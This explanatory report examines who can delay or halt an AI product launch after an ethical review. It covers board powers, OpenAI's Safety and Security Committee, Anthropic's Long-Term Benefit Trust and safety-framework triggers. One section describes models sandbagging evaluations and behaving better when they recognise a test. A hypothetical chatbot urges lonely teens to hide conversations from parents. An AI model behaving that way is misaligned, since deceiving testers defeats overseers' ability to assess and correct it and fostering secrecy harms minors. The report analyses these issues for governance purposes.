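# Who can halt an AI product launch after an ethical review finds serious risk, and who pays for stopping

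## What it means to halt an AI launch

Companies that build products on artificial intelligence (AI) usually examine them for possible harm before putting them into wider use. This report uses "ethical review" for all such examinations, including those called responsible AI review, impact assessment or safety testing. A launch is any step that puts an AI system into wider use, whether the new users are the company's own staff, a few invited customers or the public. Halting a launch means delaying, narrowing or cancelling it, or withdrawing the system if it has already launched. Whether a bad finding leads to a halt depends heavily on who receives it and what that person has the authority to do about it.

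Ethical reviews of AI have become common, but the authority to act on them has not grown as quickly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) covers 161 empirical studies of people who work on AI in companies. Recent studies describe more formal rules, internal audits and oversight boards. Yet more than 120 studies report that companies rank responsible AI work below the rest of AI development, and several describe leaders pushing back when it would cost money or delay a launch.

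### What an ethical review looks at

The international standard for AI impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025), concerns the effects that a system and its foreseeable uses may have on individuals, groups and society. Companies turn that broad aim into narrower tests. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), Microsoft sends a product to "Sensitive Use" review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The company handled more than 450 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026, alongside nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features.

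In a legal check, lawyers ask only whether a law forbids the product or exposes the company to a claim. In a quality check, engineers ask whether the product does what its designers intended. A product can pass both and still hurt people. Microsoft's reviewers raised such a case with Copilot Health, a chatbot service for medical questions. A user might ask about calf pain without thinking to mention a recent long-haul flight. If the chatbot doesn't ask about travel, its answer may be factually correct and still leave the user unsafe. A product may also endanger people who never chose it, such as passers-by whom a camera system identifies in a public square.

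The distinction between the checks matters because they carry different weight inside a company. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) draws on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight US technology companies. One interviewee recommended using the legal department as arbitrator, because a lawyer who calls something a regulatory requirement will "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Another said that a fairness problem had virtually no chance of getting attention if it posed no legal risk in the near or medium term and fixing it would greatly reduce product performance.

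### The stages at which a company can stop

A company can first halt a launch during training, when nobody uses the system yet. A halt at this stage wastes computing time and researchers' work but breaks no promise to a customer. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft promised to pause development as well as deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently mitigate.

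Internal use is the first launch, and outsiders easily overlook it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that this stage appeared to be ungoverned, although most definitions of "deploy" that it examined could be read broadly enough to include it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers of the most capable models increasingly use them internally to automate AI research. Halting that use takes a tool away from the company's own researchers and slows later products.

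Next, the company gives limited access to selected customers. Microsoft released Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings for office workers, through its Frontier programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. A halt between those dates would have disappointed only a few customers, who knew that the product might change. By the time of general release, a company has typically announced a date, signed contracts and counted on the revenue. Once the service is running, users have formed habits around it and stored records in it, and business customers may have built their own products on it. If the company has let people download the model itself, it cannot recall the copies.

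Each stage adds people who rely on the product and money that the company will not get back. Knowledge of the harm also grows with each stage, because some problems show up only when people use a product at length. A few interviewees in *Minimum Viable Ethics* accepted this as a reason to release first and correct afterwards. Others recalled that the widely reported problems after a generative AI release were ones the company had already known about but had not prioritized fixing.

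A developer can also choose an option between full release and no release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access, in which users reach the model only through the developer's servers. Restrictions can also be small. When testing an image generator, Microsoft's team found that a request for people on a trampoline might produce images of children, even though the request hadn't mentioned them. The team made its filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

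### Who decides by default

Unless a company has arranged otherwise, its directors and the executives they appoint have the power to stop at any of these stages. Delaware law is the usual reference because many large US companies are incorporated there. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a corporation's business is "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", except where the statute or the corporation's founding certificate provides otherwise. Every US state has an equivalent rule, according to the corporate law text at Open Casebook, and shareholders have no right to run the business from day to day. However, holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove the directors.

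Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. Delaware's guide, *The Delaware Way*, describes the courts as deferring to the business judgment of directors who act loyally and carefully. That deference protects a board that launches after a troubling review, and it should equally protect one that decides to wait after reading the same review. Company law is therefore a weak justification for never halting a launch.

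Members of an ethics team are employees, and they can stop a product only if an executive or the board has given them that power. Whoever gave it can take it back by rewriting the procedure or closing the team. A board may delegate its own powers to a committee, but the Delaware statute requires the committee's members to be directors, which rules out a panel of staff or visiting professors. One interviewee in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said the work of ethics teams "really can be wiped out overnight", and several participants lost their jobs before the study began or after their interviews.

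Product managers run the launch, but *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of how they handle generative AI, classes delaying a shipment among the costly, collective actions that need incentives from the organisation. Individual managers held back because they felt that responsibility lay with everyone in general. Commitment from leaders made some responsible practices up to fourteen times more likely.

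Companies can depart from the default. For instance, a committee of OpenAI's directors has the authority to delay or halt releases, and trustees who own no shares in Anthropic help choose its directors.

### Five grades of power

A review body is the person, team, board or committee that carries out an ethical review or rules on it. An override is a higher authority's decision to launch despite the review body's objection. The first four grades in the table are powers a review body may hold, and the fifth belongs to the state.

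| Grade | What the holder can do | Who may override it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Give an opinion | Nobody needs to; the person in charge of the product may ignore it |
| Advice with a written answer | Give an opinion and demand written reasons from anyone who launches against it | The same person, by signing the reasons |
| Delay | Hold the launch until the company meets stated conditions | A more senior executive or the board |
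| Veto | Forbid the launch | No one in the company acting alone |
| Regulator's or court's order | Forbid, restrict or end the product by law | A court on appeal, or the legislature by changing the law |

An advisory ethics review can appear to have more power over a launch than it does. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, colleagues told an applied scientist brought in before a major launch that there were three months left and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) concludes more generally that bodies whose role is mainly advisory are visible in the process but have limited effect.

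A duty to answer in writing doesn't change who makes the decision, but it records who made it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that some European Union rules already impose a similar duty, requiring developers to state in their model reports why they went ahead with deployment. The record may matter later. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from their officers and experts, and a director who launched despite those experts' written objection would probably find that protection harder to claim.

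Reviewers with the power to delay a launch can stop it without persuading anyone first. Whoever wants the launch to go ahead must then make the case for it. The strength of this power depends largely on how senior someone must be to override the hold, and on whether the conditions for lifting it are specific enough that nobody can claim to have met them without evidence.

The clearest model of a veto comes from medicine. Hospitals and universities submit clinical research to an institutional review board, an ethics committee that protects the people taking part. Under the US federal rule in the eCFR's *Review by institution*, officials of the institution may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one without the board's approval.

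An AI company would have trouble giving its own ethics board binding power to halt a launch. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) concludes that an external board's decisions can bind the company if both sides agree to this by contract, but that making an internal board's decisions binding is very difficult and perhaps impossible. The paper also considers a compromise in which the directors may override the ethics board if they reach the same voting majority. That would give the board a strong power to delay a launch but not to halt it, because the company could still approve the launch alone. At the time, the only ethics board with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which ruled on content moderation, not launches.

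### One chatbot, five outcomes

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a companion chatbot for teenagers on 1 March 2027. Its reviewers run 1,000 long test conversations with simulated users who say they are lonely. In 40 of them, the chatbot urges the user to keep their conversations secret from their parents. The reviewers trace the fault to a feature that remembers what users confided earlier, and engineers need eight weeks to fix it. The head of product thinks this feature is the main reason anyone would subscribe.

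If the reviewers can only advise, the head of product can read their report, add a filter that blocks a few phrases and launch on 1 March without breaking any rule. An interviewee in *Minimum Viable Ethics* guessed that product teams would choose such "band-aid solutions" nine times out of ten when the responsible AI staff weren't involved.

If she must answer in writing, she has to sign a statement that the company knew of the 40 conversations and launched anyway. She may sign it, or she may decide to switch the memory off for the first release and launch a more limited chatbot on time.

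If the reviewers have the power to delay, they hold the launch until a new set of 1,000 conversations contains at most one such reply. Three weeks into March, a competitor announces a similar product, and the head of product appeals to the chief executive, who can wait the remaining five weeks or lift the hold. Even if he lifts it, the engineers have had three weeks to make repairs, and he answers to the board for taking the risk.

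The chief executive cannot lift a veto. The company can remove the memory and submit the chatbot again, or abandon the chatbot. Otherwise it must change the rule, and how hard that is depends on where the rule is written. A board can rewrite an internal policy at its next meeting, but changing a contract with an external body requires that body's consent.

The last case involves a real law. New York's governor signed restrictions on companion chatbots on 28 October 2026, and penalties could include shutting a chatbot down, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), in force from 1 January 2027, bars companies from offering minors a chatbot that encourages them to keep their conversations with it secret. The attorney general can sue a company that has broken the law or "is about to", and can ask for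 preliminary relief, meaning an order while the case is still running. If a judge grants it, the company's board cannot overrule the order and launch in New York. The company can appeal, and it can still launch in other states because the law does not cover users outside New York.

But the attorney general must first learn of the 40 conversations, and the New York law does not require companies to file test results before a launch. California's law comes closer to requiring this. According to the CalMatters (2026) digest of the bill, from 1 July 2027 a company must document a risk assessment for minors before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and must submit to independent audits, whose reports the attorney general can request for cause. The company still decides whether to launch. In either state, the official with the strongest power to stop the product may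 depend on what a much weaker review body wrote down and on someone passing it on.

### Who decides, who pays and who gets hurt

In every version where the choice stays inside the company, executives make it. Most of the cost of an eight-week delay falls on shareholders, who lose revenue, and on other staff whose targets depend on the release date. The harm from the product falls on teenagers and their families, who have no vote on the launch. The company later pays for some of that harm through lawsuits and lost customers, but seldom all of it.

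Executives can also put a date and a price on a delay, whereas harm to users is spread over many people and is partly a forecast. Interviewees in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said many product leaders treated this harm as hypothetical. One interviewee contrasted the case for ethics work with a promise to "contribute 20% to our main goal metric by the end of Q3".

Lawmakers can move part of the cost back to the company. California named its chatbot law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, and OpenAI supported the bill, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. If a violation causes a child actual harm, the law allows the child, or a parent acting for the child, to sue the operator. Because this right to sue arises only after the injury, it can influence a launch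 only if executives expect such claims and account for them beforehand.

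## Finding out who can say no inside a company

Finding out who can halt a launch usually means reading several documents: the charter and share structure, the mandates of the board's committees, the safety framework (the company's published rules on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides), and any agreement the company has signed with a state. Reading them in that order starts with the people who can replace the directors and works down to the people who approve a particular launch.

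### How to trace the power

The board holds every power that it hasn't delegated, so the search begins with whoever elects and removes the directors. A company's certificate of incorporation sets out those rights, and a company that plans to sell shares to the public must also explain them in a prospectus. The size of an owner's stake is a poor guide to control, because one class of stock may carry ten votes a share and another none, and a class may elect certain directors but have no vote on anything else. A holder with the right to "elect and remove" directors has real power, while one who can only "nominate" or "advise" must persuade someone else.

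The reader should next check the wording of committee mandates. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) uses both weak and strong wording in a single sentence about the Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of OpenAI directors. The committee "will be briefed" by company leadership on safety evaluations, which gives it only information. It also has "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed", which lets it act on that information. "Makes recommendations" and "receives regular reports" are also weak. "Provides oversight" is ambiguous because an overseer may be able to reverse a decision or only to watch it, so another clause has to specify which. The reader should also find out who appoints the committee's members, who can remove them and whether they have their own staff.

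The safety framework may devote only a few lines to the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has sections on who is responsible for managing risk and how the company updates the framework. Both matter, since whoever can amend a rule can also remove it when it becomes inconvenient. The most useful wording pairs a named person or body with a verb such as "approve" or "reject", as in "The company shall not release the model until the committee approves it". A sentence such as "Models will be reviewed before release" leaves out who reviews them and what happens after a bad review.

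A useful test of any clause is what happens if the review body does nothing. If the committee "may delay" a launch, the launch goes ahead on schedule unless the committee learns of the problem and acts in time. If the company "shall not release until" the committee approves, the launch waits. Reviewers who can only delay a launch therefore depend on early warning, while reviewers whose approval is required can withhold it until they have seen the evidence.

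Finally, some of these powers may be written into a signed agreement with a state attorney general. A company can withdraw a promise on its website by editing the page, but breaking a signed agreement risks a dispute with the state. Duties with a deadline are easiest to check. A duty to give the state "advance notice" of a change is weaker than a duty to get its consent, though it gives officials time to object.

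### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI runs its business through a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation. According to State AG Report, the foundation alone can appoint and remove the corporation's directors, though LAist reported that it holds only a minority stake. Investors who dislike a halt therefore can't vote out the directors who ordered it.

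The decision on an individual model starts much lower down. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI explained when it updated the framework that the group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and tells leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and the Safety and Security Committee "provides oversight of these decisions". When OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address new legal requirements, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach.

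The Safety Advisory Group can only advise. In the same framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized", but that commitment doesn't specify who judges what is sufficient. Because leadership can reject the group's recommendations, it also makes that judgment, unless the Safety and Security Committee steps in.

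The committee can step in only if it hears about the problem. Company leadership briefs it on the evaluations, so some of its information comes from the executives whose decisions it oversees. OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with the safety and security teams. In August 2026, the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and divided its duties among other groups, according to the summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The committee kept its formal authority, but its four part-time directors may now find it harder to know whom to ask.

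### How the Safety and Security Committee got its power

When OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, its role was "making recommendations to the full Board" (OpenAI, 2024), and it could not stop anything itself. One of its four directors was Sam Altman, the chief executive, who would have been reviewing his own company's launches. The committee also included five technical managers, among them the heads of preparedness, safety systems and alignment science. Its first job was to spend 90 days examining OpenAI's processes and safeguards.

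The board adopted the resulting recommendations in September 2024, including one to make the committee independent. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

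At that point the committee gained the authority to delay a release and to approve a new safety framework containing the criteria for a successful launch. The power to approve the framework may matter more from day to day, because engineers work towards those criteria long before any launch date. But OpenAI wrote that the committee would exercise its oversight of launches "along with the full board", which leaves it unclear whether the committee could delay a launch if the other directors wanted to go ahead.

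In October 2025 two states made the committee's role part of a deal with OpenAI. The company wanted to reorganise its for-profit arm to raise money more easily, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the plan. On 27 October, Rob Bonta of California signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the nonprofit, which records that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation. Kathy Jennings of Delaware completed her review the next day. According to State AG Report, the commitments she obtained included a promise that the corporation would put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests.

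Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the committee would have a "pretty active role" under the deal, with the right to control safety procedures and halt the release of models. Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had, according to O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025). Both views can be right. Even if the committee's powers stayed much the same, OpenAI could no longer quietly take them away, because it had to give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

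Under the agreements, Kolter is a director of the nonprofit but not of the corporation. He may attend all the corporation's board meetings as an observer and see the information its board receives about safety decisions, but he cannot vote. Delaware also required the nonprofit to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not serve on the corporation's board, including the committee's chair. That deadline fell in late October 2026, and anyone can check compliance by comparing the two lists of directors.

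Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that nearly every director of the Foundation also sat on the company's board. Fried, a critic quoted in the article, argued that the directors were no more constrained than their predecessors had been in 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman. He conceded that they were unlikely to do anything extreme soon, but thought that a governance structure also had to work under less congenial successors. Because the same people fill most seats on both boards, anyone who appeals a decision from the corporation to the nonprofit is largely appealing to the same directors.

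The corporation's executives apparently could not override the committee, because it belongs to the nonprofit that controls them. The nonprofit's full board probably could, by replacing the members or narrowing their mandate, after giving Delaware notice. Of the five grades of power set out earlier, the committee has a delay power that only people at the very top can override. This is weaker than the veto of a hospital's institutional review board, whose refusal the hospital's own officials cannot reverse.

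### Whether anyone has used it

In an interview after the agreements, Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". "Request" is a weaker verb than those in OpenAI's announcement and Bartlett's account. Kolter may just have been describing an order politely, and a spoken remark carries less weight than a signed agreement. He declined to say whether the committee had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

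No use of the power seems to have become public in the year since. OpenAI halted some work in the second half of 2026, but that is evidence of the committee's strength only if the committee ordered the halt, or if executives stopped because they expected the committee to order one.

A committee that never blocks a launch may be weak, or it may be so strong that product teams fix problems before they reach it. Outsiders could tell the difference if OpenAI published the number of launches the committee had held back, even without naming the products. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that has often criticised OpenAI, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. He added that the commitments might still "just be the words on paper".

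### Who approves a launch at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decided together whether the company could deploy a model. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deployment, but did not need the approval of either. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so this clause may have changed.

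Anthropic's chief executive is Dario Amodei. In 2024 the company made Jared Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer. Both are co-founders and belong to the group that would control most shareholder votes after the company sells shares to the public.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its share sale, describes how the company is controlled. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose charter purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for the lasting good of humanity. Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. This duty gives directors a good defence if they halt a profitable launch, but it gives the affected people very little protection, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to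 enforce it.

The company would have five classes of stock after the sale. The table combines information from the prospectus and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, together at most 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
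| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

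The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of five people with no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an attempt to adapt ordinary corporate governance to the long-term challenges of AI. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Their power comes from the Class T share, with which they generally elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors.

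The power to choose directors is different from the power to stop a launch. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They influence a launch by advising the company and choosing the directors who oversee management. But *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the Trust could block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

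According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), the certificate of incorporation in force before the sale required Anthropic to notify the Trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The analyst presumed that the notice was meant to let the trustees act through their directors. The trust agreement wasn't public at that point, and it may contain stronger rights. Until someone can point to such a clause, it is safer to assume that the trustees have no veto over launches.

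When a decision must be made within days, the views of the sitting directors matter far more than the trustees' power to replace them. Suppose tests on a Monday reveal serious risk in a model due for launch on Friday, and the chief executive decides to go ahead. The trustees can urge the directors they elected to call a board meeting. If those directors agree and have the votes, the board can order management to wait. If they refuse, the trustees can replace them, but they must find willing candidates and get them onto the board before Friday.

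In early October 2026, the directors elected by the Trust did not have a majority of the votes. One of their four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, loops noted. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held the other three. Shareholders had elected three directors: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break a tie if he had no conflict of interest, so in the example above he could have cast the deciding vote on whether to overrule himself. Filling the vacant seat would restore the Trust's majority.

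The trustees' backgrounds also affect how they would use their influence. Anthropic states in the prospectus that the Trust is meant to bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Lichtenberg lists four serving trustees and one vacancy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke once chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. None of them made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

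### How the founders and shareholders can overrule the Trust

The founders' single Class F share would carry 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Issuing more stock would not reduce that percentage. Seven co-founders own the company that holds the share, and a majority of them decides how to vote it. Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven could control the outcome. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the Class A holders. The arrangement ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven remaining in the company.

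The founders can't use their 50.1% to dismiss the Trust's directors, because the Class F share has no vote in electing those seats. The Trust therefore has the larger say in who sits on the board, even though the founders have the larger say in general shareholder votes. To remove the Trust's influence, the founders would have to change the Trust itself.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a "failsafe" to protect stockholders from the trustees' actions, which lets a supermajority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to grow over time as the technology became more powerful. The certificate that loops examined in October 2026 contained no such override, and converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock needed the Trust's own consent. The analyst therefore inferred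 that the override must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

Mowshowitz read the full prospectus and concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. That would make the Class E shares quite important, though they vote only on limited matters. In a dispute over a dangerous model, employees could stop the founders from removing the Trust's power. Their interests are mixed, because those who also own ordinary shares would lose money from a long halt, but many employees would know more about the danger than any outside investor.

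Anthropic warns investors that buying its Class A stock would generally not let them affect the outcome of any shareholder vote. They could still sell their shares, and a falling price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or pay staff in stock. This share structure therefore keeps impatient investors from voting out executives who want to halt a launch, but those executives would still face financial pressure. It also protects executives who want to launch against the wishes of more cautious shareholders.

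If enough founders left and the Class F share lapsed, Class A holders would then elect three directors, and the Trust, whose share has no expiry date, would still choose the other four. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI

Other large developers leave the decision to executives and internal councils. The table draws on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) and its Sensitive Use reviews, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025), and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025). xAI is now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI. Companies revise these documents often, so it is worth checking for a later version before relying on a row.

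| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can override | Is any use public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Teams that write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable | An internal governance body, which must find the safety case adequate before general release | Senior executives and the board of its parent, Alphabet | None known |
| Microsoft | The Office of Responsible AI, which runs Sensitive Use reviews; technical teams for the most capable models | For the most capable models, executive officers or their delegates | The chief executive or the board | Yes: Microsoft refused a California law enforcement agency's request for face recognition |
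| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team, which can approve, ask for more tests or require safeguards | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive and controlling shareholder | None known |
| SpaceXAI | "Risk owners" responsible for particular dangers | Management, by default | Elon Musk, chief executive and controlling shareholder | None known |

Google DeepMind's rule has the strongest wording, because a general release waits until the governance body is satisfied. If the body does nothing, the model stays unreleased. But the body's members work for the company, and their superiors can reorganise the body or change the framework. At Meta, the leadership team needs nobody's approval, so reviewers must persuade the team every time.

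Even among companies with similar formal structures, the board's power to halt a launch depends on who controls the shareholder votes. At Meta and SpaceXAI, the chief executive controls most of the votes, so a director who insisted on a halt against his wishes could lose the seat. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its directors could overrule the chief executive without him being able to remove them. At Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control a majority of the votes, though neither is chief executive.

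SpaceXAI's directors also have no legal duty to balance profit against a public purpose, unlike those of Anthropic and OpenAI. xAI dropped its status as a public benefit corporation before it joined SpaceX, according to an August 2025 CNBC report that the Future of Life Institute (2026) cites on company structure.

Microsoft's public refusal concerned one customer. A company that turns down a single sale loses that contract but can keep selling the technology to everyone else. The refusal therefore gives little evidence of whether the same reviewers could hold back a flagship model that Microsoft had already announced and customers were waiting for.

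## Deciding which findings oblige a halt

Someone with the authority to halt a launch still has to decide whether a particular finding is bad enough. Without a written rule, people argue about this shortly before the launch date, when they already know what they would lose by stopping. In the companion chatbot case, the head of product can point out that 960 of the 1,000 test conversations went well, and the reviewers can offer only their opinion that 40 bad ones are too many. A trigger is a finding that obliges a halt under a written rule. If the company had agreed a year earlier that a second bad conversation would stop the launch, the reviewers would only have to report the count. To launch anyway, the head of product would have to ask openly for an exception.

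With a trigger in place, engineers also know what to build before the deadline. Anthropic (2026) reviewed its safety framework after two and a half years and credited it with prompting better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons, because the framework had made such safeguards a condition of launching. Most large developers now have rules of this kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the independent model tester METR, lists thresholds of dangerous capability among the elements they share.

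### A number or a judgment

A measured threshold, such as a maximum rate of bad replies, is hard to dispute once the result is in. But the people who set it may have chosen a poor test, and engineers may tune the product to pass it. Reviewers who rely on judgment can consider a worry that nobody thought to measure, but they can also give in to pressure little by little without breaking a rule.

Developers of the most capable models rely heavily on judgment. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but its Safety Advisory Group then decides by "holistic judgment" whether a model has reached the official threshold. A model can therefore exceed an indicative threshold without reaching the official one. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024, arguing that preset tests might miss new risks or signal danger too early. It revised its threshold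 for AI that can automate AI research in April and again in July 2026, when it admitted in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A company can combine a numerical threshold with reviewers' judgment. It halts the launch if a test result exceeds the threshold, even if people dispute the test, and lets reviewers object on other grounds when the result is below it. A faulty test will sometimes delay a launch, but engineers can often fix a test faster than a product.

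### When the tests are inconclusive

A rule that reviewers must clear a launch before it goes ahead suits harms that a company can't undo, such as those from releasing a dangerous model for download. Applying it to every small change would greatly slow ordinary software work, so the company has to define which launches must wait. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers new frontier models, significant new agents (even those only staff use), and updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. An update that changes a chatbot's personality but not its abilities would normally fall outside the framework.

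Making a launch wait for clearance achieves little if reviewers must clear any product they can't prove is dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". OpenAI used similar reasoning in August 2026, when it paused some work on its Astra model. It explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the highest threshold for cyberattacks.

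This burden of proof becomes harder to meet as models improve. Once Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are usually available by the time such a study ends. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway, at what it called a reasonable cost. If the only safe response had been to stop for a year, the same uncertainty would have put the company under much more pressure to change the rule.

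### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell a test from real use. Such a model may deliberately do badly when testers measure its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave unusually well when they examine its conduct. OpenAI has a workable rule that testers who can't overcome sandbagging must use a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored if it had tried.

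Good conduct in a test is harder to correct for, because testers cannot put a limit on how differently the model might behave outside it. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing", and gives this as a reason it cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting its own recommended standard for preventing sabotage by AI systems.

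Reviewers should not clear a model just because it behaved well in a scenario it recognised as a test. They need other evidence, such as records from a limited release. If the model misbehaved in such a test, the finding should still count, though someone will object that the model was only playing along with an artificial scenario. Reviewers can also ask engineers to restrict what the model can access, so that misconduct would do less damage.

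### The current clauses compared

The table compares the latest published versions of three safety frameworks. OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 version when it assessed Astra in September 2026. The approval rule for Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes from a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms.

| Framework | Finding that acts as a trigger | What the company must then do | What can relax the rule |
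|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | "High": the model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | Have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment | A rival's release with weaker safeguards |
| OpenAI, version 2 | "Critical": the model opens a new kind of route to severe harm | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same |
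| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The model can automate AI research, and Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its competitors are careful | "Delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Loss of the lead, or evidence that a competitor is careless |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | The model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" | Hold broad deployment until an internal body approves a safety case | The body's own judgment of what risk is acceptable |

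OpenAI's thresholds are fairly concrete. In biology, a model is "High" if it helps a novice create a known biological threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 would. It is "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. In AI research, one sign that a model is "Critical" is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

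The required response is much vaguer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Two executives could disagree about whether the same test results showed a "sufficiently" low risk without either of them breaking the rule.

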